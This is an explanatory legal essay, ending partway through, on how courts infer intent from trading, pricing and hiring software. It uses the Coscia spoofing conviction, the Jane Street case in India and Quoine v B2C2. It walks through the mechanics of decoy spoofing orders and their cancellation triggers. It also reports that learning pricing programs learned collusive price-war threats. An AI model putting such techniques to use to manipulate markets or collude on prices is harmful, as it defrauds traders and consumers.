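# How courts infer purpose from algorithms in price-fixing, discrimination and market manipulation cases

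## What the law asks about a state of mind, and why software makes it hard

Many laws forbid an act only when the person behind it had a particular state of mind, which lawyers call intent. For example, a trader may cancel an order unless they placed it meaning to cancel it, and rival shops may charge the same price as long as they didn't agree to do so. Courts learned to find intent from people's letters, conversations with colleagues and testimony about their reasons. Companies now leave a large share of pricing, job screening and trading to software, often without anyone telling it to do anything unlawful.

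An online shop sells kettles and lets a program set its prices. The owner's only instruction to the program is to make as much profit as possible. The program tries out prices and records the results, and after a few months its data show that whenever it raises the price of a kettle, the shop's only two rivals raise theirs within a day. It keeps raising prices, the rivals keep following, and customers pay more. The owner has never spoken to either rival, and the engineer who wrote the program has never heard of the shop. Who, if anyone, meant to do wrong? According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of having used a similar algorithm, Project Nessie. Amazon rejects the allegations, and the case is ongoing.

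### Levels of fault

Criminal law sorts states of mind into levels. The clearest list is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for US states to adapt, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. To illustrate the levels, this section uses a hypothetical statute that makes it an offence to cause prices to rise across a market.

- Purpose: the result is the person's "conscious object". The shop owner buys the program in order to push up every seller's prices.
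- Knowledge: the person is aware that the result is "practically certain". The owner only wants profit, but has read the program's reports and knows that the rivals will follow.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The vendor warned that this might happen, and the owner switched the program on anyway.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care. The owner never looked.
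- Liability without fault, or strict liability: the state of mind is irrelevant. Prices rose and the owner's program did it.

Proof of a higher level also satisfies a law that requires a lower one. The Code treats a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true as knowing it, unless the person actually believes otherwise, so an owner gains little by refusing to open the reports. The Code also counts a conditional purpose as a purpose, with a narrow exception. This matters because nearly everything a program does is conditional (if the rival's price goes up, raise ours), and the person who writes such a rule can have the purpose long before the condition is met.

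Most of the trouble with algorithms may concern knowledge of harm rather than a desire to cause it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, argues that a program is more likely to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing another goal than by aiming at it. English lawyers discuss such side effects under the term oblique intent, and their stock example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes.

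Motive is the reason a person wants a result, and it is distinct from intent. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official despite his good motive. A bad motive does not prove intent by itself either, since every shop owner would like higher prices.

### Proof when nobody confesses

The trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s that Ashton quotes, told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" and had to go by what he did, what he said and all the circumstances. In principle the question is what this defendant foresaw, not what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The two are hard to separate in practice, because the more obvious a consequence is, the less a jury believes a defendant who denies foreseeing it.

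Courts reason about businesses in much the same way. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a dominant cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, copying all eight on the letter, to demand a minimum price for first-run films and an end to evening double features. The Supreme Court had no direct evidence that the distributors had talked to one another, but it inferred that they had acted together because they adopted the restrictions almost unanimously, in a sharp break with their earlier practice. The US government describes the case in *Hub-and-spoke arrangements* (2019), a note for the OECD.

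A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat the states of mind of its people as the company's, which is called attribution. Under US federal law, a company is generally responsible for what an employee did, knew and intended if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule for crimes in 1909, in a case about a railway's illegal rebates. Some courts have also combined what several employees each knew, but they are more reluctant to find an intent that no single person held.

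This chain is hard to apply to software. The *Model Penal Code* counts a corporation, but not a program, as a "person", and defines an "act" as a "bodily movement". Someone who uses a program as a tool to commit a crime is guilty in the ordinary way. Liability is harder to assign when a program has learned harmful conduct that nobody asked for. A prosecutor might try to treat the program's owner as an accomplice, but as Ashton explains, that requires somebody else to have committed the crime, and a program cannot commit one. The prosecutor is left with the owner's own state of mind, and the owner may have known very little. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) leaves open whether anyone should evaluate the human's mental state or the model's when a human hands a controversial decision to an AI.

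### Price-fixing: was there an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US price-fixing statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, but it does not prohibit high prices. A plaintiff has to show an agreement, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described as a "meeting of minds" in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). That ruling was on allegations, not yet on proof. A plaintiff can prove the agreement with circumstantial evidence. Once competitors have agreed on prices, a court need not ask what they hoped to achieve or whether it worked, so almost all of the inquiry into their state of mind is about whether they agreed.

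Rivals may watch each other as closely as they like, as long as they make no agreement. When they keep prices high this way, economists call it tacit collusion, and it is generally lawful in the US. In *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015), the Ninth Circuit explained how it spreads. A firm that can easily reverse a price rise can risk going first, confident that everyone will gain if the others follow. The court called this "follow the leader" and noted that it requires no prior agreement. The kettle shop example works the same way, except that a program takes the place of people. On those facts alone, section 1 covers neither the shop's owner nor the rivals.

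The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) set out what a plaintiff must allege to survive a motion to dismiss (an early request to end a case). Telephone customers had sued the regional companies that emerged from the break-up of AT&T, alleging that the companies all obstructed newcomers in similar ways and stayed out of one another's territories. The complaint quoted the chief executive of one company, Qwest, as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might turn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Court still ruled for the companies, because their parallel conduct was as consistent with each company's separate interest as with a conspiracy. A complaint must contain enough facts, taken as true, to suggest that the defendants agreed, but it does not have to make an agreement probable.

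Lawyers call the extra facts "plus factors." The Third Circuit names at least three types: a motive to fix prices, action against the defendant's own interest, and evidence implying a traditional conspiracy. The US note to the OECD adds abrupt changes in business practice and communication among the competitors.

Competitors can also coordinate through a common partner, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The partner is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and the agreement among the spokes is the rim. Without a rim there are only separate deals between the hub and each spoke, and courts judge those more leniently, weighing harm against benefit. The dispute in the guitar case was over whether there was a rim. Guitar Center, the largest US instrument retailer, had pressed five manufacturers to set minimum advertised prices, and all five did. Buyers alleged six plus factors,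 but the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their price-fixing claim. The majority reasoned that alleging a shared motive only restates the fact that each firm's profits depend on the others' prices. The manufacturers had adopted their policies over several years, and each had its own reason to please an important customer. One judge dissented, objecting that the majority had dismissed the factors one at a time when together they did suggest an agreement. When the hub is a pricing program, the same dispute arises over whether the firms agreed with one another or each just bought the same product.

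### Discrimination: treatment and impact

US discrimination law offers two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally treated people worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. A disparate impact claim does not require intent. It applies when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Which claim a plaintiff can bring depends on the law in question. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, allows both, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a measure with racially unequal effects violates the Constitution only if discriminatory intent lay behind it.

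Software complicates this through proxies, which are permitted data that stand in for forbidden data, as a postcode can for race. A lender who uses postcodes because they track race engages in disparate treatment. But a program trained on past loans may rely on postcodes without anyone having chosen them or noticed that they track race, and then disparate impact may be the only viable claim. In the suit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, the court rejected a claim of intentional discrimination but let a disparate impact claim proceed.

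Federal agencies are meanwhile abandoning disparate impact. In July 2026 the Education Department decided to treat disproportionate harm to a group of students as discrimination only if it is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The FTC followed in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). It reasoned that a discrimination charge without specific intent exceeds its authority and effectively makes companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent bias in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), and civil rights advocates were fighting a similar rollback in lending (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd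 Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). But an agency cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII lets workers bring their own disparate impact suits.

### Market manipulation: mostly intent

Spoofing means placing bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them, so that other traders believe in supply or demand that isn't there. Honest traders cancel orders all the time, and a spoofer's order looks like anyone else's on the screen, so the intent is what makes it an offence. A death can be established before anyone asks who is to blame, but there is no spoofing without the intent. Ashton, drawing on the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee, concludes that offences of this type are especially hard to enforce when the trader is an algorithm. Not all manipulation rules require intent, and recklessness is enough under some US rules against market fraud.

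### Where a purpose might show in software

Evidence of a program's purpose could come from its code, its target, its data, the messages people wrote about it, or its behaviour. How useful each source is depends on how the program came to behave that way.

Some software carries out rules that a person wrote. A rule such as "If the nearest rival raises its price, match it" is a human plan written as code, and the code is about as good evidence of that person's purpose as a signed memo. Messages between the programmer and the client can show why they wanted the rule.

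Other programs optimise a stated target. People write down the target, such as profit or occupied rooms, and a method for calculating the best action, but they don't write the actions. The target is often weak evidence of purpose, because nearly every business pursues profit. The details around it can be better evidence, such as whether someone included rivals' profits in the calculation or removed a limit on price rises, and whether the data included competitors' confidential figures.

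A learning program's behaviour comes from training or from trial and error. People choose the target and the data, but the code mainly describes how to learn, so it doesn't contain the eventual pricing strategy. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which two copies of a simple learning program, competing in a simulated market, learned to answer a price cut with a far larger one. The threat of a price war kept prices high, though nobody had programmed that threat. The best evidence for such a program is probably its behaviour, including when experts rerun it under test, together with what the staff wrote once they noticed it.

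Ashton sees an advantage here over cases with human defendants, since an expert can inspect how an algorithm works. If the algorithm calculated how likely a result was, the expert can observe that figure. But some learning programs never forecast the results of their actions. They learn only which actions tend to be rewarded, so a court must still rely on inference.

### When a court gets to see the evidence

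The defendant company holds most of this material, and a plaintiff in a US civil case gets access to it only partway through. The defendant commonly responds to the complaint with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so a plaintiff who wins at this stage has not yet proved anything. Next, in discovery, the parties hand over documents and data and answer questions under oath. This is usually when outsiders first read the code. Either side can then seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. At that stage, the evidence in a price-fixing case must tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. If the case goes to trial, a jury or judge decides what happened.

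The sequence is hard on people who sue over software, because they must allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can see how the program works. The U.S. Supreme Court required this in *Twombly* because discovery can account for as much as 90 percent of the cost of litigation, according to a memorandum it cited, and a company may settle a weak claim to avoid that expense. The dissenting judge in the guitar case pointed out that the courts faulted the buyers for failing to set out the terms of the pricing policies, even though the early discovery they had obtained did not cover those terms.

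The parties can also settle at any stage, which usually leaves the question of intent unresolved. Before the guitar buyers sued, the FTC had accused the industry's trade association of organising meetings at which competitors discussed prices. The association accepted an order to stop, paid no fine, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

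## Coscia and Jane Street: reading manipulation from a trading program and from trading patterns

*United States v. Coscia* is a rare case about a trading program that went to a jury. In 2015 jurors in Chicago convicted Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in 2017. His was the first conviction under the US anti-spoofing statute, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). The jurors heard from the programmer, learned the program's rules and saw the record of its trades. Plaintiffs in most cases about algorithms have none of this evidence when they sue.

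In 2010, Congress outlawed spoofing, which the statute defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A bid is an order to buy, an offer is an order to sell, and an order is executed when somebody trades against it. Prosecutors must prove that the trader had this intent when placing the order, but they don't have to prove that the price moved.

### How a decoy moves a price

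An exchange's order book lists all open orders, so traders can see how much others want to buy or sell at each price. The table below is an invented order book for corn futures, which are contracts to buy or sell corn at a later date. The highest bid is $3.04 a bushel and the lowest offer is $3.05, so anyone who wants to buy immediately has to pay $3.05. A spoofer wants to buy five contracts at $3.03.

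| Price | Before | With the decoys | When the small bid fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.07 | 40 for sale | 140 for sale | 140 for sale |
| $3.06 | 30 for sale | 130 for sale | 130 for sale |
| $3.05 | 20 for sale | 120 for sale | 120 for sale |
| $3.04 | 20 wanted | 20 wanted | none |
| $3.03 | 5 wanted (spoofer) | 5 wanted (spoofer) | 5 bought (spoofer) |
| $3.02 | 30 wanted | 30 wanted | 50 wanted |

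At first no seller has a reason to accept the spoofer's bid, because someone else is bidding $3.04. The spoofer then offers another 100 contracts at each of the three higher prices. The book now shows 390 contracts for sale instead of 90, against bids for only 55. Other traders, many of them using programs that react to the balance of orders, expect the price to fall. Those bidding $3.04 lower their bids to $3.02, and a seller who fears a further drop accepts the best remaining bid, which is the spoofer's. The spoofer then cancels the decoy offers for all 300 contracts. A corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so buying five contracts at two cents a bushel below the earlier asking price saves $500. To sell the corn at a high price, the spoofer reverses the process, using a small offer and large decoy bids.

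The decoys are risky for the spoofer. If a real buyer takes the 100 contracts at $3.05, the spoofer has accidentally made a large sale while trying to save two cents on a small purchase. A spoofing program therefore needs a way to withdraw the decoys before anyone trades against them, and the evidence against Coscia was strongest on this point.

### What Coscia's program did

Coscia hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks starting in August 2011. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) goes through one round of trading in copper futures. Prices are in hundredths of a cent per pound.

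1. Coscia's software offered a few contracts for sale at 32755, above the market price.
2. It placed large buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750, so that demand seemed to be climbing towards the small offer.
3. Somebody bought the five contracts on offer at 32755.
4. The software bid for five contracts at 32750 and put 184 contracts up for sale on the other side, first at 32770 and then at 32765.
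5. Somebody sold it the five contracts at 32750, and it immediately cancelled the large orders.

All this took about two-thirds of a second. The profit was one tick (the smallest possible price change) on each of five contracts, or $62.50 in total under the exchange's standard terms. The software repeated the routine tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders, and Coscia earned $1.4 million.

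The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as another trader filled part of a large order or the small order filled completely. The small orders had no comparable protection against being filled.

Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other firms' algorithms to react, and said that the large orders were designed to avoid being filled. The trading records fit that account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of the large ones. On the Intercontinental Exchange, the figures were about 52% and 0.5%. That exchange's compliance director told the jury that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate, and that Coscia was the only trader they had looked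 at in that period who used two sizes with completely different rates. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders.

Before the trial, lawyers for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, asked Coscia under oath why the program cancelled the large orders whenever they risked being filled, but not the small ones. "That's just how it was programmed," he answered. At trial he added that this carried less risk and that he thought it was common sense. His lawyer argued that the orders were real because anyone could trade against them while they were open. The jury convicted Coscia on all counts, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison and two years of supervised release.

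### From the design to the intent

Coscia made no decision about any particular order during those two-thirds of a second. The court inferred his intent from the rules he had commissioned beforehand. A person who cancels an order by hand may have changed their mind. That explanation is much less plausible when fixed rules cancel the order, because the program contained the instruction to cancel before it placed the order.

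The time limit probably matters most among the three triggers because it would cancel every large order within moments unless another trader got to it first. If someone took part of an order, the second trigger withdrew the rest. Ripple argues that the triggers, read together, "clearly indicate an intent to cancel", and that the trading record supports this. Because Coscia had asked for this design, it was evidence of his own purpose, and the court did not need to consider whether software can have intentions.

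Coscia replied that he meant to cancel his orders only under certain conditions, as honest traders often do. A stop-loss order, for example, sells once the price reaches a certain level, and a fill-or-kill order cancels unless the whole order is filled immediately. The court answered that traders use such orders to trade when conditions are right, whereas Coscia designed his large orders to avoid being filled. The distinction is slightly less clear than the opinion suggests, since a fill-or-kill order can also be canceled almost instantly. But a trader who places one wants it filled, while Coscia's scheme would have failed if other traders had regularly filled his large orders.

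Coscia also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. This is a good objection to any case built on the cancellation rate alone, because his large orders in Chicago went unfilled 99.92% of the time, which is not very different. The court's legal answer was that someone whose conduct clearly falls under a law can't challenge it as vague on behalf of others whose conduct might not. The gap between the fill rates of his small and large orders is a more convincing answer. If he had been cancelling because the market kept moving, as other fast traders do, one would expect his small orders to go unfilled about as often. His point about risk explains why someone might withdraw a large order sooner, but not why he kept placing large orders that he was so anxious not to fill.

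Coscia argued more broadly that the statute was vague because Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to what is "commonly known to the trade", although the trade had no settled definition and the regulator had issued no rule. The court held that the words in brackets after "spoofing" defined the term and gave fair warning. It added that the intent requirement limits prosecutors' discretion, since they can charge only people who they believe a jury will find intended to cancel their orders when they placed them.

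On appeal, the Seventh Circuit asked only whether any rational jury, reading the evidence in the prosecution's favour, could have found the intent beyond reasonable doubt. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that cancellation triggers are enough to prove intent without a witness like Park.

### Thakkar: the programmer as defendant

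The roles were reversed in the prosecution of Jitesh Thakkar, where the programmer was on trial and the trader was a witness. Thakkar ran a software firm near Chicago and had built a tool for Navinder Sarao, who traded stock-index futures from London. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

The exchange filled orders at the same price in order of arrival. Thakkar's tool had a "back-of-book" function that slightly changed the size of Sarao's order whenever another trader joined the queue behind it, which sent the order to the back again. Like Coscia's triggers, the function kept the order visible to other traders but unlikely to be filled.

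The US Justice Department charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing, so it had to prove what Thakkar himself knew and intended. At the 2019 trial, after the prosecutors presented their evidence, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy because they had not shown an agreement with Sarao. The jury could not reach a verdict on the other charges, and the prosecutors then dropped them.

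A hung jury doesn't settle any question of law, but comparing the case with Coscia shows that the strength of code as evidence of intent depends on what the defendant knew about its planned use. Coscia had specified how his software should behave and then profited from it, so its design was strong evidence of what he wanted. A contractor who writes a function to order may know much less about what the customer plans to do with it, so the same kind of code can be weak evidence against the contractor.

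### Athena Capital: trades that were meant to go through

Some manipulation does not depend on cancelled orders. In October 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, issued an order against Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York. The order concerned the firm's trading in the last two seconds of almost every trading day during six months of 2009. Athena paid $1 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

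The Nasdaq exchange sets its closing prices in an auction, and shortly beforehand it announces which shares have more buyers than sellers or the reverse. If a share had too many buyers, Athena would commit to sell in the auction at the closing price, whatever it was. Athena then had to acquire the shares. It used an algorithm it called "Gravy" to buy many of them in a burst just before the close, which could push up the price at which it was about to sell.

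Athena actually bought and sold these shares, and a firm that has promised to deliver shares has an obvious reason to buy them, so the trades alone were ambiguous. The SEC relied on messages and the program's configuration. Employees had written about "owning the game", and according to the order they knew that Gravy moved prices, monitored how much, and configured it to do so. Athena had concentrated its purchases where they would move the price most, whereas code that splits a purchase into small pieces suggests a buyer who wants to avoid moving the price.

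The general rule against securities fraud that the SEC applied requires a culpable state of mind, but not the intent to cancel that the spoofing statute requires. The emails helped to show that Athena's staff understood what their program was doing.

### Jane Street: purpose inferred from the trades

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has built its case against the US trading firm Jane Street mainly on trading records. Its interim order of 3 July 2025 accuses four Jane Street companies of manipulating an index of bank shares. The order's findings are provisional, and SEBI issued them before a full hearing. No tribunal has yet ruled on the accusation.

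The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order. SEBI began looking at the firm in April 2024, after press reports about a lawsuit in which Jane Street complained that others were using its secret strategy for Indian options. The options were on Bank Nifty, an index of twelve bank shares. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option when it falls. Their payout depends on the index's closing value on the day they expire.

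Trading in Bank Nifty options is far larger than trading in the underlying shares. On 17 January 2024, the expiry day that SEBI examined most closely, options turnover was 353 times the turnover in the twelve underlying shares, after SEBI converted the options into equivalent amounts of stock. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, and many presumably judged prices by the index. A firm that could raise the index by buying shares might therefore gain much more on options than it lost on the shares.

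SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this in two stages. The index had opened sharply lower that morning after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Until 11:47, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth a net 43.7 billion rupees, more than any other participant, and often paid more than the price of the previous trade. Over the same period it bought puts and sold calls, together a bet of about 321 billion rupees on a falling index, or 7.3 times the size of its share and futures purchases.

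In the first eight minutes of trading, as the index climbed by some 600 points, Jane Street bought about 920,000 puts that would pay out if the index closed below 47,200, at no more than 290 rupees each. From 11:49 until the close, the firm sold practically all the shares and futures it had bought, at a loss. The index fell and the options gained value. Just before the close, the puts were trading at 1,135 rupees. SEBI puts the firm's profit for the day at 7.35 billion rupees.

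SEBI inferred that the purpose was to move the index, because nobody would otherwise buy so many shares aggressively in the morning and sell them aggressively at a loss in the afternoon. It found the same pattern on 15 of the 18 days covered by the order. On the other three, it alleged that the firm had pushed the index late in the day.

#### How strong is the inference?

SEBI tried to measure how far Jane Street's trades had moved prices. It added up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it, and attributed the remaining movement to everyone else. By this count, the firm's purchases that morning pushed up the price of an ICICI Bank share, which cost only about 1,000 rupees, by 1,652.85 rupees, while the rest of the market pushed it down by 1,659.30, for a net fall of 6.45 rupees. SEBI also calculated that Jane Street pushed the index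 up by more than 49,000 points when it stood near 47,000. Taken literally, this would mean that the index would have been below zero without Jane Street. The figures are good evidence that the firm was buying impatiently, but they don't show how much lower the index would have been if the firm had stayed out.

The way SEBI chose the days is also a problem. It ranked them by Jane Street's profits on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and then focused on those when options expired. SEBI stresses in its order that profits are no sign of illegality and that its findings rest on the trading patterns. But a sample of the firm's most profitable days doesn't show how often similar trades lost money, which would help to show whether Jane Street was controlling the index or had correctly bet on its direction.

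Jane Street told its staff in July 2025 that the trades were basic index arbitrage. Option prices imply a value for the index, and if that value is higher than the cost of the underlying shares, a trader can buy the shares and sell the index through options. The trade profits when the two prices converge, and it tends to push them together. SEBI itself describes such arbitrage in its order as the reason prices in the two markets stay linked. On this account, the morning purchases lost money but had an economic reason because they were one half of a larger trade.

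The mismatch in size is the hardest fact to reconcile with this defence. In a pure arbitrage the two halves roughly offset each other, but Jane Street's options position was more than seven times as large as its position in shares and futures. Jane Street may have had a legitimate reason to bet on a fall that day, when there was bad news for banks, but arbitrage would then explain only a fraction of its trading.

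Jane Street also disputes that its trades moved the index. Its lawyer told the appeal tribunal in October 2026 that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of its trading, and that they rose when it was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). If that is true of most of the days in the order, it seriously weakens SEBI's account. A single day would prove little either way, since the firm could have tried to move the market and failed.

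SEBI has one piece of evidence about state of mind that doesn't come from the trades. In February 2025 the exchange, acting on SEBI's instructions, cautioned Jane Street by letter to avoid certain trading patterns and very large positions. SEBI says the firm made commitments in reply and was running very large options positions again by May. After the letter, the firm could hardly claim to be unaware of SEBI's concerns, although it could still believe SEBI was wrong.

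SEBI may not need to prove a guilty mind. In *SEBI v. Kanaiyalal Baldevbhai Patel*, a 2017 case about trading ahead of other people's orders, India's Supreme Court held that the regulator's rules against fraudulent trading don't require one, and that SEBI only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. An inference that would leave a criminal jury in doubt could meet that standard.

#### The money and the appeal

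SEBI barred the four companies from the Indian market and ordered them to deposit 48.4 billion rupees in what it called unlawful gains. That was about $570 million at the time, out of the $4.3 billion Jane Street had made from trading in India in a little over two years (Fortune, 2025). The firm deposited the full amount on 14 July 2025 (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025) while reserving its right to challenge the order, and SEBI lifted the ban. By October 2026 Jane Street had not resumed trading in India.

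Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025, and since then the two sides have argued mostly about documents. Jane Street says that SEBI withheld records it needs for its defence. It told the tribunal that earlier surveillance reports by the exchange and by SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan (2026), *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). SEBI replies that its order is based on a much broader investigation than the earlier internal review (Outlook Business, *Sebi vs Jane Street*). It has also accused the firm of stalling by asking for an "absurd" amount of data (VCCircle (2026), *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*).

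The remaining dispute is partly over the names of the traders on the other side of Jane Street's deals, which SEBI removed from the records. SEBI says the names are irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion with those traders. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on access to the records, and SEBI told it that the matter was still at the investigative stage, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). The decision on access will not settle what the trades were for.

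### Europe: manipulation defined partly by its effects

European Union law puts less weight on intent. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 treats an order or trade as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price. Under this part of the definition, the authorities don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The trader has a defence if they show that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has accepted.

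The article then lists examples, one of which explicitly covers algorithmic and high-frequency trading. It applies to placing, changing or cancelling orders when this has one of the effects just described, or works through deception, and does so in one of several ways. The orders may, for instance, disrupt or delay the exchange's trading system, make genuine orders harder to pick out, or create a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, in particular by starting or reinforcing a trend. Coscia's large orders would fit that last description even without testimony about decoys. Another example is buying or selling at the opening or close of the market with the effect, or likely effect, of misleading investors who rely on the displayed prices, which is close to what the SEC described at Athena.

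A rule of this kind can also reach a learning program that was not designed to manipulate the market. This matters because trading programs have learned to collude in simulations. But the rule may also catch firms that did not know what their software was doing, and regulators must decide when a signal is misleading, which is hard in a market where most orders are never filled. A separate EU directive of 2014 keeps the intent requirement for criminal liability, obliging member states to make market manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

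## Quoine v B2C2: the programmer's knowledge stands for the program's

On the night of 19 April 2017, a trading program sold cryptocurrency on a Singapore exchange at about 250 times the market price. Nobody knew about the trades until the next morning. The exchange then reversed them, and the program's owner sued. The judges had to decide what the owner had known about contracts that two computers had made. This civil contract case went through a full trial and an appeal, so the findings rest on tested evidence.

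### The fault and the trades

Quoine ran an exchange for trading one cryptocurrency against another. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, constantly placing orders to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program placed these orders, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program, so the program lost access to those prices and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported the failure was off.

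Over the next six days, customers used up most of the remaining orders. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), two customers, a trading firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders left, Quoine's system calculated that they no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. For Pulsar, it first paid about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, then accepted increasingly expensive offers up to 1 bitcoin. After that, the cheapest offers were from B2C2, an English trading firm, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin.

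B2C2's program sold 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the rate of $1,200 per bitcoin that its software used internally, B2C2 received about $3.7 million for ether worth some $15,000. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but Quoine's system didn't check whether customers could pay. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although under its own terms a filled order was "irreversible".

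### Where the price of 10 bitcoin came from

Maxime Boonen, a co-founder of B2C2, wrote almost all of its trading software. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on each side of the exchange's order book. If the order book was empty, the calculation would fail and the program would stop, so Boonen gave it fallback figures called deep prices. The fallback for selling ether was at first close to infinity and later about 50 bitcoin. On 16 June 2016, ten months before the trades, he lowered it to 10 bitcoin.

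Boonen testified that the earlier figure had applied to every currency pair. Once B2C2 began trading bitcoin against the volatile South African rand, he no longer thought a single figure was safe, so he gave each pair its own price. He wanted a price that the exchange would not reject and that was high enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

Quoine's expert, Vikram Kapoor, saw signs in the code of a less innocent purpose. The fallback price for buying ether was so low that the buy orders fell below the software's minimum size, which meant that only the sell order went out in his simulation. The software limited how much ether B2C2 could sell, but not how much bitcoin it could receive in return. B2C2 had also changed its code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's mistake.

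The judge, Simon Thorley, accepted B2C2's explanations that the minimum size kept out trivial orders, that the limit on ether protected B2C2 from trading too much of a currency Boonen considered risky, and that the change on 13 April was routine. Boonen admitted that he would have hoped to make a profit if anyone traded at the fallback price. Thorley called this "opportunistic" but not "sinister".

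B2C2's code was weaker evidence of purpose than Coscia's. A program that must never stop needs a fallback price, and a cautious trader would set it high. Coscia's cancellation triggers had no equally good innocent explanation, and his programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. Since the B2C2 code was consistent with both sides' accounts, much depended on Thorley's view that Boonen was an honest witness.

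### Why a contract case turned on knowledge

A contract usually binds someone who entered it by mistake. Under Singapore law, however, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other actually knew. In an earlier case, an online shop had accidentally advertised a $3,854 printer for $66, and the courts refused to enforce the orders of buyers who had realised that the price was an error. If the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, a court can still set the contract aside under the more flexible rules of equity, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

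The printer buyers had seen the price before they ordered, but nobody at B2C2 saw the prices until the trades were complete. The legal scholars Low and Mik pointed out that, read literally, the exception could never apply to anyone who trades by program, because a person who doesn't know that a contract exists can't know that the other side is mistaken about it.

Quoine asked Thorley to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor that night, where B2C2 would have noticed that the price was absurd. Thorley refused because they had chosen to trade without any human involvement. He compared the program to a kitchen blender, which does only what people have set it to do. But the person who switches on a trading program may have no idea how it works, whereas someone using a blender knows what is in it. Thorley therefore looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, when he wrote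 the relevant part of the program. Boonen had not believed that a trade at 10 bitcoin could only result from a mistake, so B2C2 won.

### The appeal: a longer period

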